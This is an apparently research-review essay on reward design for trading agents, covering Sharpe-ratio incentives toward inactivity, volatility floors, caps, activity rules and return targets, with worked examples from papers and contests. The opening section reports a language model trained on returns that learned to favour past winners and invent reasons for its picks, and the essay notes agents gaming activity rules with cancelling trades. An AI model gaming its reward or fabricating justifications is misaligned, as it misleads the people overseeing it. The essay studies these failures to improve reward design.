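In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read financial news and choose up to five stocks. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus the market index's return and trading costs. They used the Sharpe ratio only to evaluate the results. The portfolio weights always added to 100%, so the model could not reduce its exposure by taking smaller positions.

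Training with returns as the only reward produced a different degenerate strategy. The model's return in the Chinese test market rose from 32.6% to 37.6%, but its score from another model for how well the evidence, reasoning and decision fitted together fell from 0.90 to 0.44. In the US market, its return fell from 16.9% to 12.6%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to favour past winners and invent reasons for choosing them.

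Sun and colleagues then tried multiplying the return by the reasoning score. A 5% loss then reduces the reward by 5 points with perfect reasoning but by only 1 point with a reasoning score of 0.2, so the score scales gains and losses rather like the size of a position. The average reasoning score was 0.71 on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones. They take this as evidence that the model wrote worse reasoning to soften its losses. But the model did not know the outcome when it wrote, and the gap may instead exist because poorly reasoned picks lose more often.

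Their preferred reward multiplies gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s, where s is the reasoning score, so better reasoning always helps. It raised the average score to 0.97. It also encourages risk, whereas a stability-weighted reward discourages it. At s = 1, a stock that is equally likely to beat or trail the index by 10% has an expected reward of (15 − 10)/2 = 2.5 points, although its expected excess return is zero.

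*Trading-R1* (2025) lets a model choose not to trade. To discourage "degenerate HOLD behavior", it rewards holding when the price barely moves and penalises holding when the price moves further. This precaution doesn't show how often models would hold without it.

The nearest thing to a comparison is in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), which tests an agent with and without risk feedback:

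| | Return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With risk feedback | 42.3% | 9.8% | 7.70 | 4,306 |
| Without risk feedback | 46.8% | 10.3% | 7.95 | 4,337 |
| Buy and hold | 25.7% | 17.2% | 2.91 | 770 |

Slippage is the cost of trading at worse prices than expected. If these figures are totals, the two agents probably traded about equally and far more than the buy-and-hold portfolio. Risk feedback lowered the return by about 10% and volatility by 5%, so the agent did not switch to holding cash. The averages cover only three random seeds, and Sharpe ratios near 8 are so high that the test was probably much easier than real trading.

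Anyone who runs the missing experiment will need a baseline trading rate, because language-model traders are often inactive even without a reward for stability. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) reports 7.5 million model calls that led to about 300,000 blockchain actions, or one for every 25 calls. In a second system, 231,638 turns led to 14,596 completed trades, or about one for every 16 turns. The settings around the model influenced behaviour more than the written strategy did, and each step up on a risk slider raised leverage by 0.425. An agent trained on the Sharpe ratio that traded on 5% of its turns might therefore be no less active than other agents with the same settings.

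## What does a floor under the risk measure change?

Exposure cancels out of the Sharpe ratio, so an agent rewarded on the ratio has no reason to take a position of useful size. A volatility floor stops this cancellation for small positions by setting a minimum for the risk figure in the denominator. An agent that shrinks its risk below that minimum gives up return without lowering the denominator any further.

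### Hard floors and added constants

With a hard floor f, the score is

score = wμ / max(wσ, f)

When the agent's volatility, wσ, is below the floor f, the score rises in proportion to position size. Above f, the score is the ordinary ratio μ/σ, and position size again makes no difference.

Some designers add a constant e to the denominator instead:

score = wμ / (wσ + e)

This score rises with exposure at every size, but by less and less. It reaches half the ordinary ratio when wσ equals e, and 90% of it when wσ is nine times e. For the example asset, with μ = 5%, σ = 20% and f = e = 2%, the scores are:

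| Exposure w | No floor | Hard floor | Added constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.227 |

Under the hard floor, an agent that keeps nine-tenths of its money in cash gets the full score. The added constant gives it a reason to invest that cash too, but also distorts comparisons between larger strategies. Suppose one fund returns 3% with 2% volatility and another returns 12% with 10%. Their ratios of return to volatility are 1.5 and 1.2, and a hard floor of 2% leaves both unchanged. Adding 2% to each denominator changes them to 0.75 and 1.0, which reverses the ranking.

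The two forms also differ when another part of the reward favours low risk. Subtracting c times the volatility from an ordinary Sharpe ratio pushes the best exposure towards zero, however small c is. With the hard floor, the best exposure is f/σ, or 0.1, for any c below 12.5. With the added constant, the best exposure falls as c rises, from about 1.0 at c = 0.1 to 0.25 at c = 1 and 0.01 at c = 10. When c is above 12.5, inaction is best under either form.

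### Constants that only prevent division by zero

Many programs already add such a constant, but it is far too small to affect the agent's choices. With e = 0.00000001, which is one two-millionth of the constant in the table, an agent that puts $100 of a $1 million account into the example asset still gets 99.95% of the full ratio.

TensorTrade, an open-source toolkit for building trading agents, adds 0.000000001 to the denominator of its Sharpe reward. It calculates the reward from changes in net worth in currency, not percentages, so for an account in dollars the constant is a billionth of a dollar. The risk-free rate, zero by default, is in the same units, so entering 0.04 to mean 4% subtracts four cents per step, whatever the size of the account.

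TensorTrade's Sortino reward discourages tiny positions, apparently by accident. The code squares losses but not gains, then takes the square root of the combined series' standard deviation. When changes in net worth are well below a dollar, the gains determine most of that standard deviation, so the score shrinks with the square root of the position size.

A constant has much more effect if the designer adds it to the variance before taking the square root. The square root of 0.00000001 is 0.0001, so the same number acts like a volatility constant ten thousand times larger.

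Dividing by the variance itself creates a different incentive. Khubiyev, Semenov and colleagues (2025), in *Finance-Grounded Optimization For Algorithmic Trading*, train networks to maximise

score = mean profit / (variance of profit + ε)

Without ε, halving every position would double this score. With ε, the best exposure is √ε/σ, so how much the agent should invest depends on a number added for numerical stability. The example asset has a daily volatility of about 1.26%, so if ε were 0.00000001, the agent should invest 0.8% of its money.

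Khubiyev and colleagues describe this objective as scale-invariant and worry that positions could grow without penalty. Their numerical example divides by the standard deviation, but under the printed formula, increasing positions from 0.01 to 100 would cut the score from about 10,000 to about 1. The network trained on this objective still traded, and made 12.8% in the test. The system scaled positions to satisfy a limit on their total size, which may have kept the network from shrinking them.

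### Choosing the size of the floor

A designer can set the floor by multiplying the smallest useful exposure by the asset's volatility. If the agent should invest at least half its money in an asset with 20% volatility, the floor should be 10%.

The floor fixes the amount of risk, not the amount invested. To reach it, the agent has to invest everything if the asset's volatility falls to 10%, but only a quarter of its money if volatility rises to 40%. A designer who wants a constant exposure would have to adjust the floor as volatility changes.

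The floor must also be set for the same period as the volatility it limits. An annual floor of 2% corresponds to 0.126% a day, or about 0.049% an hour for US stocks. If a designer mistakenly applies the 2% floor to daily volatility, it is equivalent to an annual floor of 32%. The example asset then stays below the floor even at full exposure, so the reward becomes profit divided by a constant. If the designer instead applies the 0.126% floor to annual volatility, it has no effect once the agent invests more than 0.6% of its money.

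The length of the measurement window matters too. Quantopian first proposed dividing each day's return by the volatility of the previous 90 days, and later used 63. An agent that has stayed at the floor could increase its exposure tenfold on the last day of a contest. Its expected return that day would be ten times larger, but its 63-day volatility would typically rise by only about 60%. A leverage limit like Quantopian's prevents this.

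### A floor inside the differential Sharpe ratio

Abbade and Costa use a hard floor in the step-by-step version of the ratio. They replace the running variance with ε whenever it falls below ε, then take the square root, so the floor on volatility is √ε. They do not give a value for ε or compare agents trained with and without the floor. Their list of tuned settings includes the averaging horizon and the drawdown penalty but not ε.

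Judging by the algebra, a floor should have two benefits. The first is smaller spikes in the reward. For the agent that lost 1% after 500 days in cash, a floor of 0.5% would change the reward from about −12 to about −2. Abbade and Costa also include the newest return in the volatility figure, which alone would limit the reward to about −8.

The floor also gives an agent with small positions a reason to enlarge them. Without the floor, an agent that has a profitable record and looks one step ahead does best to keep its exposure unchanged. With the floor, if the agent's volatility is a fraction q of the floor, it does best to multiply its exposure by roughly 1/q², which is about four at half the floor and one at the floor.

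However, the printed reward differs from the original in a way that favours inactivity, and the floor does not correct this. In the notation used earlier, the printed reward is z − ½sz² instead of z − ½s(z² − 1). Once the running averages settle, an agent with a steady Sharpe ratio of s receives −s/2 per step on average, while an agent that only holds cash receives zero.

The trained agents kept trading, and the best returned 34% in testing with 19% volatility, so the code may contain the missing term. With volatility that high, the floor probably had no effect on the final policy unless ε was very large.

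### What a cap does

A cap limits the ratio itself, whatever the agent's risk. The nearly idle trader B had a Sharpe ratio of 5 against trader A's 0.3. A cap of 3 still leaves B's score ten times A's, while a hard floor of 2% lowers B's score to 0.005. But the floor doesn't change the ratio of 6 from a backtest that shows a 60% return with 10% volatility. Such a ratio is more likely to come from luck or overfitting than from skill, and a cap limits how much an agent can gain by pursuing it.

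Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Learnable Wavelet Transformer for Long-Short Equity Trading and Risk-Adjusted Return Optimization*, combine a cap with an added constant. Their network trades US stocks hourly, and one term in its training loss, which the network tries to minimise, is

loss = exp(−α × min(3/√K, mean return / (volatility + ε)))

Here K is 1,638, the number of trading hours in a year, so the cap is 0.074 per hour or 3 per year. Once the ratio passes the cap, this term stops influencing training and the other terms drive it, mainly one for predicting price direction. Li and colleagues added the cap to keep unrealistically high ratios from dominating. They do not give values for α or ε.

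After training, they divide all positions by the average position size in a validation period, so that average exposure is close to 1. This cancels any uniform shrinkage during training, whatever the value of ε. It is a sensible correction for a ratio that ignores position size, but it cannot fix a network whose positions are all zero, and it would enlarge positions that are small because the network detected no worthwhile trades.

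Li and colleagues tested the whole Sharpe term, but not the cap or the constant separately. Across six industries and ten random seeds, adding the term raised the average Sharpe ratio from 1.40 to 2.16 and the average return from 47% to 61%, calculated from the industry results. (The printed averages with the term are lower, at 2.00 and 55%.)

These results need checking. Maximum drawdown fell by 38.05%, give or take 0.01 percentage points, in all six industries, and the Sharpe ratio rose by about 43% in five of them. Separate experiments on different stocks would almost never agree so closely.

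Caps, like floors, need to suit the time scale of the data. *ARTEMIS* (2026), which describes a market-prediction model, penalises ratios above 2 on daily data, or about 32 when annualised. This is more than ten times the limit that Li and colleagues chose, so the penalty would affect only extreme cases. *Reward Functions*, from the documentation of another trading toolkit, TorchTrade, describes a Sharpe reward clipped between −10 and 10. If the ratio is daily, the upper limit is about 159 when annualised.

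Some contests cap scores for the same reason. CrunchDAO's *Spearman correlation score* describes a forecasting contest that gives everyone above the 90th percentile the same score in each round, to discourage overfitted models.

### Interest, drawdown and short records

Even with a floor, the designer still needs to subtract the return on idle cash. If cash earns 1% and the designer forgets to subtract it, a hard floor of 2% gives the example asset a score of 0.30 at full exposure and 0.75 at an exposure of 0.1. Pure cash scores 0.5, so doing nothing still scores higher than investing everything.

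A user of PortfoliosLab, a portfolio-analysis site, ran into the same problem with no floor in place. When the user tried to maximise the Sharpe ratio, the site recommended putting over 99% of the portfolio into a fund of floating-rate US government notes, whose interest follows short-term Treasury rates. A site representative explained in 2023 that the default risk-free rate was 0% because rates differ between regions.

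Gothic Hedge Society's *Scoring for an example student* shows the correction in a student trading contest. It subtracts the three-month Treasury rate, divided by 252, from each day's return. At a rate of 4%, that is about 0.016% a day. The simulated account also has to credit that interest.

The same kinds of floor work for the Sortino and Calmar ratios. A floor of 5% under the maximum drawdown reduces the eleven-day record's Calmar ratio from about 2,300 to 4.5. That is still high, because the formula annualises eleven days of return but not the drawdown. Maximum drawdown never shrinks as a record lengthens, so a floor that matters in the first month may have no effect after five years. A Sortino floor has to be scaled to the length of a step. *AEL* calculates its ratios from four periods per trading day, so an annual floor of 2% on downside deviation would be 0.063% per period.

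A TorchTrade example applies a similar idea to a penalty. The penalty is zero until the drawdown passes 10%, then equals five times the drawdown at every step. This lets an agent take moderate positions without being penalized. But just past 10%, the penalty jumps to 0.5 per step, as much as the reward for a 65% gain. Like other penalties on the level of drawdown, this gives an agent that has passed 10% a strong reason to gamble on a recovery.

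Short records make any risk estimate unreliable. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), every agent's annualised Sharpe ratio, calculated over seven days, swung between roughly −20 and +20. With five normally distributed returns, measured volatility is less than half the true volatility about 9% of the time, and an estimate that low more than doubles the Sharpe ratio.

One remedy is to pull the estimate towards a prior value, a volatility the designer considers typical:

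adjusted variance = (n × measured variance + k × prior variance) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of returns, and k is the number of returns the prior counts as. With a prior volatility of 20% and k = 20, an agent with almost no measured risk gets an adjusted volatility of 9.8% after 63 days, 5.4% after a year and 1.8% after ten years. The protection against tiny positions therefore fades as the record grows, unless the designer uses a fixed-length rolling window.

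The effect depends on which variance the designer adjusts. Adjusting the variance of the whole account, as above, penalises small positions. Adjusting the asset's variance and then multiplying its volatility by exposure corrects for lucky samples, but exposure again cancels out of the ratio.

### What a floor costs

A floor undervalues strategies whose risk is truly low, as a participant in Quantopian's contest complained in *Simulating High Leverage Execution of Q low volatility market neutral strategy*. Under a 2% floor, a program that returns 3% with 1% volatility scores 1.5, the same as one that returns 6% with 4% volatility. Without the floor, the first program would score 3, twice as high as the second.

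Below a hard floor, extra risk does not reduce the reward, so an agent gains by dropping a hedge or concentrating its portfolio if that raises its return even slightly. An agent that is also penalized slightly for risk will settle exactly at the floor, which the designer meant only as a lower limit.

A floor also cannot make a losing agent trade, and may lead it to stop sooner. Suppose the example asset loses 5% a year instead of gaining it. Without a floor, the ratio is −0.25 at every exposure, so cutting positions gradually does not help. With a hard floor of 2%, the score is −0.25 at an exposure of 0.1, −0.025 at 0.01 and zero at no exposure. Once exposure is below 0.1, every cut improves the score. Cutting exposure is right if no profitable strategy exists, but an unskilled agent that pays fees early in training gets the same signal, even if it could have learned to make money.

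## Do minimum-activity rules and return targets keep an agent working?

A volatility floor removes the reward for shrinking a position, but an agent can still choose not to trade. A designer can require activity, for instance with a minimum position, or set a return that the agent has to reach. But agents can satisfy activity rules with positions that cancel out, and a return target can lead them to take too much risk.

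### Ways to require activity

Each of the common rules has a cheap way to comply:

| Rule | Cheapest way to comply |
|---|---|
| Minimum exposure | Buy one asset and short a nearly identical one |
| Minimum turnover | Buy something and sell it straight back |
| Minimum number of trades | Trade a single share repeatedly |
| Charge for not taking part | Submit a random answer |
| No "do nothing" option | Choose the least risky option left |

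A designer can enforce a minimum exposure as a hard limit, with a program that scales up any portfolio below the minimum. This guarantees compliance but may amplify noise. If the minimum is 0.25 and the agent's positions add up to 0.001, the program multiplies them by 250, which can turn meaningless differences between assets into sizeable positions.

Another method is to charge the agent c for each unit of exposure below the minimum. Suppose the minimum is 0.5 and the reward has a variance penalty with λ = 10. Without the rule, the best exposure to the example asset (μ = 0.05, σ = 0.20) is 0.0625. With the charge it becomes

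w = (μ + c) / (2λσ²) = (0.05 + c) / 0.8

until it reaches the minimum. A charge of 0.1 raises exposure only to 0.19, and full compliance takes a charge of 0.35.

The designer can also let the training program find the right charge:

new c = max(0, c + η × (minimum exposure − average exposure))

Here η sets the speed of adjustment. The charge rises while the agent invests less than required and falls when it invests more. In this example, the charge should settle at 0.35. But the formula uses only average exposure, so an agent could comply by investing everything half the time and nothing the other half.

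At an exposure of 0.5, the agent's score under the original reward is −0.075, so it would score higher by doing nothing. The designer's rule forces the investment that the designer's penalty discourages. Lowering λ to 1.25 would make 0.5 the best exposure without any rule, and the agent could still cut its position when the opportunity got worse.

### Rules in three contests

The M6 competition, which ran from March 2022 to early 2023, offered $300,000 in prizes for forecasting and investing in 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) report in *The M6 forecasting competition* that a team's positions, counting long and short alike, had to add up to between 25% and 100% of its capital. The organisers returned any portfolio below 25% as invalid, because they expected teams to "make at least some investment and take some risk".

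The investment score was return divided by volatility, with no risk-free rate subtracted, and uninvested money earned nothing. Investing more therefore scaled return and volatility by nearly the same proportion, so a team that invested 25% of its money would get almost exactly the same score as one that invested 100% in the same mix of assets. The rule prevented empty portfolios but gave teams no reason to invest more than the minimum.

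It also did little to stop a team from protecting an early gain. Suppose a team gains 10% in the first quarter of the year at an annual volatility of 20%, and its later trades earn nothing on average. If it stays fully invested, its ratio for the year is about 0.5. Cutting exposure to 25% raises the ratio to about 0.92, nearly as high as the 1.0 it would get by holding only cash.

Makridakis and colleagues found that, among the 30 best teams, those with lower exposure tended to score higher. Shrinking every position equally cannot explain this, because it would not change the ratio. Teams may have varied their exposure over time, or cautious teams may have chosen better portfolios, but 30 teams are too few to tell.

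M6 did not require continued effort. If a team missed a round, the organisers reused its last entry. Of the 163 teams that competed for the whole year, 39 submitted only once and 26 submitted a new entry every time. Four of the five winners of the investment challenge were among those 26, but across all teams the number of submissions was only weakly related to performance.

Owens (2017), in *Asset Allocation Contest*, reports that the Society of Actuaries required entrants in its 2017 contest to choose at least four asset classes and put at least 10% in each. The rule was meant to make it harder to win with a random guess while still allowing large bets, such as 70% in one class and 10% in each of three others. In the part of the contest that rewarded only the final value, more than a third of entrants put at least half their money in one class. Others put more than half in several similar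 classes, which provide little more diversification than a single class if they rise and fall together.

CrunchDAO penalized forecasters for missing rounds. Its contest scored entrants by the rank correlation between their predicted ranking and the actual one, averaged over the last 12 rounds, with a missed round counted as −5%. A random ranking has an expected correlation of zero, so entrants who did no forecasting were still better off, on average, submitting a random ranking than skipping the round.

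None of these contests ran the same field with and without its rule, so we don't know how much idleness the rules prevented.

### Positions and trades that cancel out

A hedged pair shows how weak a minimum-exposure rule can be. Suppose two assets each have 20% volatility and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. An agent puts 0.5 of its capital into the first and shorts 0.5 of the second. Its variance is

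0.5² × 0.2² + 0.5² × 0.2² − 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.2² = 0.0002

Its volatility is therefore about 1.4%, the same as if it held 7% of its capital in one of the assets and the rest in cash, but it qualifies as fully invested under the rule. At M6's minimum of 25%, the pair's volatility would be about 0.35%.

In M6, three-quarters of the 148 teams with original portfolios took less risk than an equal-weight portfolio of all 100 assets, while only 31% earned a higher return. Makridakis and colleagues note that low risk was easy to achieve because teams could hedge with short positions. Many probably hedged only partly, since the average team's daily volatility was still 0.9%, compared with 1.2% for the equal-weight portfolio.

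A designer could count net exposure instead, subtracting short positions from long ones, but this would exclude every market-neutral strategy. Requiring a minimum volatility would rule out the hedged pair and still allow real long-short strategies, although an agent could meet the requirement by betting at random.

Random bets can do well in a contest. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, simulated the M6 contest using the actual market returns and teams that picked their positions at random. On average, the score needed to reach the top 1% was 29.8 in the simulations and 26.2 in the real contest. A statistical test found no evidence that any team had a higher expected score than the others (p = 0.93). Some teams may still have had skill, because one year is a short time to detect it.

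Staněk also shows that a team can improve its chance of winning without predicting anything. A leading team can hold a similar share of short positions to its rivals, so that market moves affect them all alike and leave the ranking unchanged. A team that is behind can choose a different share, so that market moves can change the ranking. Both teams would satisfy any minimum-activity rule, but they are trading to protect or improve their rank rather than to find good investments.

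Turnover rules are just as easy to satisfy. An agent that must trade 5% of its capital a day, the minimum in Quantopian's later contest, trades 12.6 times its capital in a year. If every trade costs 0.1%, the agent can comply by making trades that cancel out, at a cost of 1.26% of its capital a year. Because that cost is the same every day, it adds nothing to the variance, so a stability penalty does not discourage these trades.

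Limits on the trades themselves can block some of these tricks. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for intraday photovoltaic trading* (Abate, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a solar producer that may sell only its forecast surplus and buy only to cover a forecast deficit, and cannot do both for the same hour of delivery. These limits work because the producer has a physical quantity to trade, which most financial traders do not have.

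### Bonuses for trading

Rewarding the agent for each trade causes a different problem, because the agent should then make as many tiny trades as it can. Suppose each trade earns a bonus b in the reward and costs a fraction f of its value. A trade of size q then earns b − fq even if it makes no profit. However small the bonus, this amount is positive when q is less than b/f.

A bonus proportional to the value traded avoids this but encourages unprofitable trades. If the fee is 0.10% and the bonus is 0.04%, any trade with an expected gain above 0.06% raises the agent's expected reward, but trades with an expected gain below 0.10% lose money on average. If the bonus is larger than the fee, the agent can raise its reward indefinitely by repeatedly buying and selling the same asset.

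Designers of trading rewards often worry more about too many trades than too few. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* penalizes its agent for both transaction costs and overtrading, partly to discourage it from closing a position and needlessly reopening it.

*Trading-R1* penalises holding only if the price leaves a narrow band. Every trade incurs a cost, and the penalty for betting the wrong way has its own multiplier.

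The size of the holding penalty matters because the model has to decide before it knows whether the price will move. Suppose the price is certain to leave the band, a correct trade earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1.5, and trading costs 0.1. The table shows how confident the model must be before trading is better than holding:

| Penalty for holding | Required chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64% |
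| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 44% |

With a penalty of 0.5, a model that cannot predict the direction at all should guess. It would look active, but its trades would lose an average of 0.35 points each.

A rule that forces an agent to act makes it do worse when there is no good action to take. An agent that can only buy, and must keep 25% of its capital in an asset that loses 5% a year, loses 1.25% of its capital a year. Mohl and colleagues' market makers did worse when they had to place orders at every step. For solar producers, high imbalance prices in 2021 and 2022 could make it more profitable to leave surplus energy unsold until settlement than to sell it during the day, so a minimum-trading rule would have cost them money.

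### Requiring a return

A designer can ask for results by telling the agent to minimise variance subject to a required mean return m. With one asset, the requirement fixes the exposure:

w = m/μ

Inactivity is no longer allowed, because its mean return is zero. Cancelling trades don't help either, since they earn nothing. But exposure now moves in the wrong direction when the opportunity changes. For an asset with 20% volatility, the best exposures are:

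| Mean gain μ | Variance penalty, λ = 1 | Required mean of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| 4% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3% | 0.375 | 1.00 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The agent with a variance penalty invests less as the asset gets worse, while the agent with a required mean invests more and, at a mean gain of 2%, would have to borrow.

Checking whether the agent meets the requirement is also difficult. At an exposure of 0.6, its volatility is 12%, and estimating its mean annual return to within 3 percentage points (two standard errors) would take 64 years of data. If the training program uses recent results to adjust the pressure to earn more, it will mostly respond to luck and push the agent to take more risk after a bad run. A simulator can provide enough data, but the data is useful for this only if the simulator's average returns resemble those of the real market.

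In another part of its 2017 contest, the Society of Actuaries could withdraw $800 from each portfolio every trading day from April to September, which acted as a kind of return target. The last portfolio with money left would win, or the most valuable one if several survived. A cash portfolio that started with $100,000 and earned nothing would run out after 125 trading days, almost exactly the length of the contest. Owens reports that entrants diversified more in this part than in the one that rewarded only the final value.

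### Comparing the agent with a benchmark

Subtracting a benchmark's return from the agent's reward does not discourage idleness if the variance penalty still applies to the agent's own return, because the best exposure stays the same. An agent in cash does have a negative reward whenever the benchmark rises, but the agent cannot affect the benchmark, so the subtraction lowers every policy's score equally.

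The best policy does change if the penalty applies to the difference between the agent's return and the benchmark's. With the example asset as the benchmark, the score is

score = (w − 1)μ − λ(w − 1)²σ²

The best exposure is now 1 + μ/(2λσ²), which approaches 1 as λ grows. Cash scores −0.09 at λ = 1, so the agent should stay invested. However, holding the benchmark scores zero with no risk, so it replaces holding cash as the null action. The same incentive leads some fund managers to copy their index.

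The designer can also scale the benchmark to the agent's own volatility. If S is the agent's Sharpe ratio and S₀ the benchmark's, the agent's excess return is

wσ × (S − S₀)

An agent with a better ratio than the benchmark gains by taking larger positions, while one with a worse ratio does best by not trading. These incentives are right if the designer wants only skilled agents to trade. The formula does not penalize a skilled agent for staying idle, but the agent would gain by trading.

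Abate and colleagues subtract a no-trading baseline from the reward only to make learning easier, and they say subtracting it cuts the reward's variance by a factor of about a thousand. From 2021 to 2024, their agent earned significantly more than a policy of not trading during the day in all four Nordic price zones they tested. This shows that the whole system worked, but not how much the new reward contributed.

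Penalising only losses is a milder change. For the example asset with normally distributed returns, the best exposure is about 1.9/λ under a penalty on squared losses, compared with 0.625/λ under a variance penalty. The agent invests about three times as much at the same λ because gains are no longer penalised. An agent that does nothing has no losses, so a fixed cost or a minimum position can still make inactivity the best choice.

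### A target that caps gains

Halperin and Itkin (2026), in *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, penalise the squared distance between the agent's final result and a target. Their final result includes a charge for risk, but the effect is easiest to see with profit alone. The expected penalty is

(mean profit − m)² + variance of profit

The agent therefore loses as much for beating the target by 5 points as for falling 5 points short. Halperin and Itkin acknowledge that this caps the upside and defend it as suitable for an institution that wants to track a stated return.

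Used alone, such a target can also lead an agent to invest very little. The best exposure to a single asset is mμ/(μ² + σ²), which is 0.12 for the example asset and a target of 10%, and gives a mean profit of about 0.6%. The designer would have to set a target of 85% to make the agent invest everything.

Halperin and Itkin prevent a retreat into cash with a separate penalty on the total amount invested. Their risk penalty is zero for a portfolio that holds all 14 funds equally, so the null action is an equal holding. They tested the agent over periods of 31 and 63 trading days, using an artificial signal that they made by adding noise to the actual future returns. The annual targets and results on test data were:

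| Period | Signal strength | Target | Agent's return | Equal holding's return | Agent's volatility | Agent's turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days | 0.1 | 10% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% | 0.54 |
| 31 days | 0.2 | 10% | 12.3% | 10.9% | 8.2% | 1.15 |
| 63 days | 0.2 | 10% | 4.3% | 1.3% | 8.1% | 2.27 |
| 63 days | 0.2 | 20% | 4.4% | 1.3% | 6.2% | 3.89 |

Signal strength is the share of the variation in the next day's returns that the signal is meant to explain. Real forecasts of daily returns rarely explain even 1%, so these results show how well the agent uses information, not what it could earn.

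With the weaker signal, the agent earned less than the equal holding but was less volatile. Halperin and Itkin say the cap partly limited its performance. That is plausible, but all these results use the symmetric penalty, so they do not measure how much the cap reduces performance. The risk penalty may matter more. Halperin and Itkin suggest that it should be about as large as the signal's contribution to the reward, and that a much larger penalty would determine the agent's positions. In their experiments, the penalty was 7 to 15 times as large as that contribution.

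When the target at 63 days was doubled, turnover rose by 72% but return rose by only 0.1 percentage points. This fits the paper's warning that an overambitious target produces more trading without much more profit. But the run with the doubled target also used a different setting for how far the agent may depart from its starting policy. In the text, the new value of that setting is 5 and the Sharpe ratio halves, while in the table the value is 25 and the ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.71. The comparison is weak evidence about targets until someone reruns it with only the target changed.

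### When the agent cannot reach the target

Suppose an agent must reach a mean gain of 3%, cannot borrow, and has to choose between an asset with a mean gain of 2% and 20% volatility and one with 2.1% and 60% volatility. A program that raises the weight on returns whenever the agent falls short will keep raising it forever, until risk hardly matters. The agent should switch to the second asset once returns have more than 320 times the weight of variance. Setting a maximum weight prevents the endless increase but lets the agent miss the target.

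A deadline can produce the same gamble faster. An agent that is 5% short with one period left has a 0.6% chance of catching up if it holds an asset with 2% volatility and no expected gain. With 20% volatility, its chance is 40%. If the reward depends only on reaching the target, the agent should choose the riskier asset. One version of this gamble is adding to a losing position in the hope that the price will recover. The currency-trading reward in *Decomposable Reward Modeling* would discourage this because it penalises adding to a losing position more heavily than adding to a winning one.

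The designer can avoid both problems by estimating in advance what a good policy could earn and setting the target below that. When no policy can earn a positive return, the target should allow the agent to stop.

### Adding the risk penalty later

If the agent is idle because it gave up before learning the task, the designer can train it without a risk penalty at first and raise λ as it improves. For a task that gives 1 point for success and nothing for failure, λ has to stay below 1/(1 − p), where p is the success rate. That limit rises from 2 at a success rate of 50% to 20 at 95%. Some agents learn more slowly than others, so raising λ in line with the measured success rate is safer than raising it after a fixed number of steps.

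*Risk Perspective Exploration in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares scheduled and fixed risk settings in simulated battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents on a schedule began by seeking risk and moved gradually to the intended setting. They learned faster and finished with better results than agents with fixed settings, especially in some of the hardest battles. But longer schedules gave worse results, which the paper attributes to agents still exploring when they should have been settling on a strategy. The scores measure success in battle, not whether the agents became suitably cautious.

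Greenberg and colleagues' maze experiment suggests that they may not, because gradual scheduling alone led the agent to take the short, dangerous route. The agent's best score on worst-case results came early in training. A designer who uses a schedule should therefore check that the agent is cautious as well as active, and save copies of it from different stages of training.

A schedule also cannot help an agent whose final reward favours inactivity. If a fixed cost makes doing nothing the best policy above a certain λ, an agent that has learned to trade well at λ = 0 should stop trading when the schedule passes that point. If it keeps trading, it has not yet learned the best policy for its current reward.
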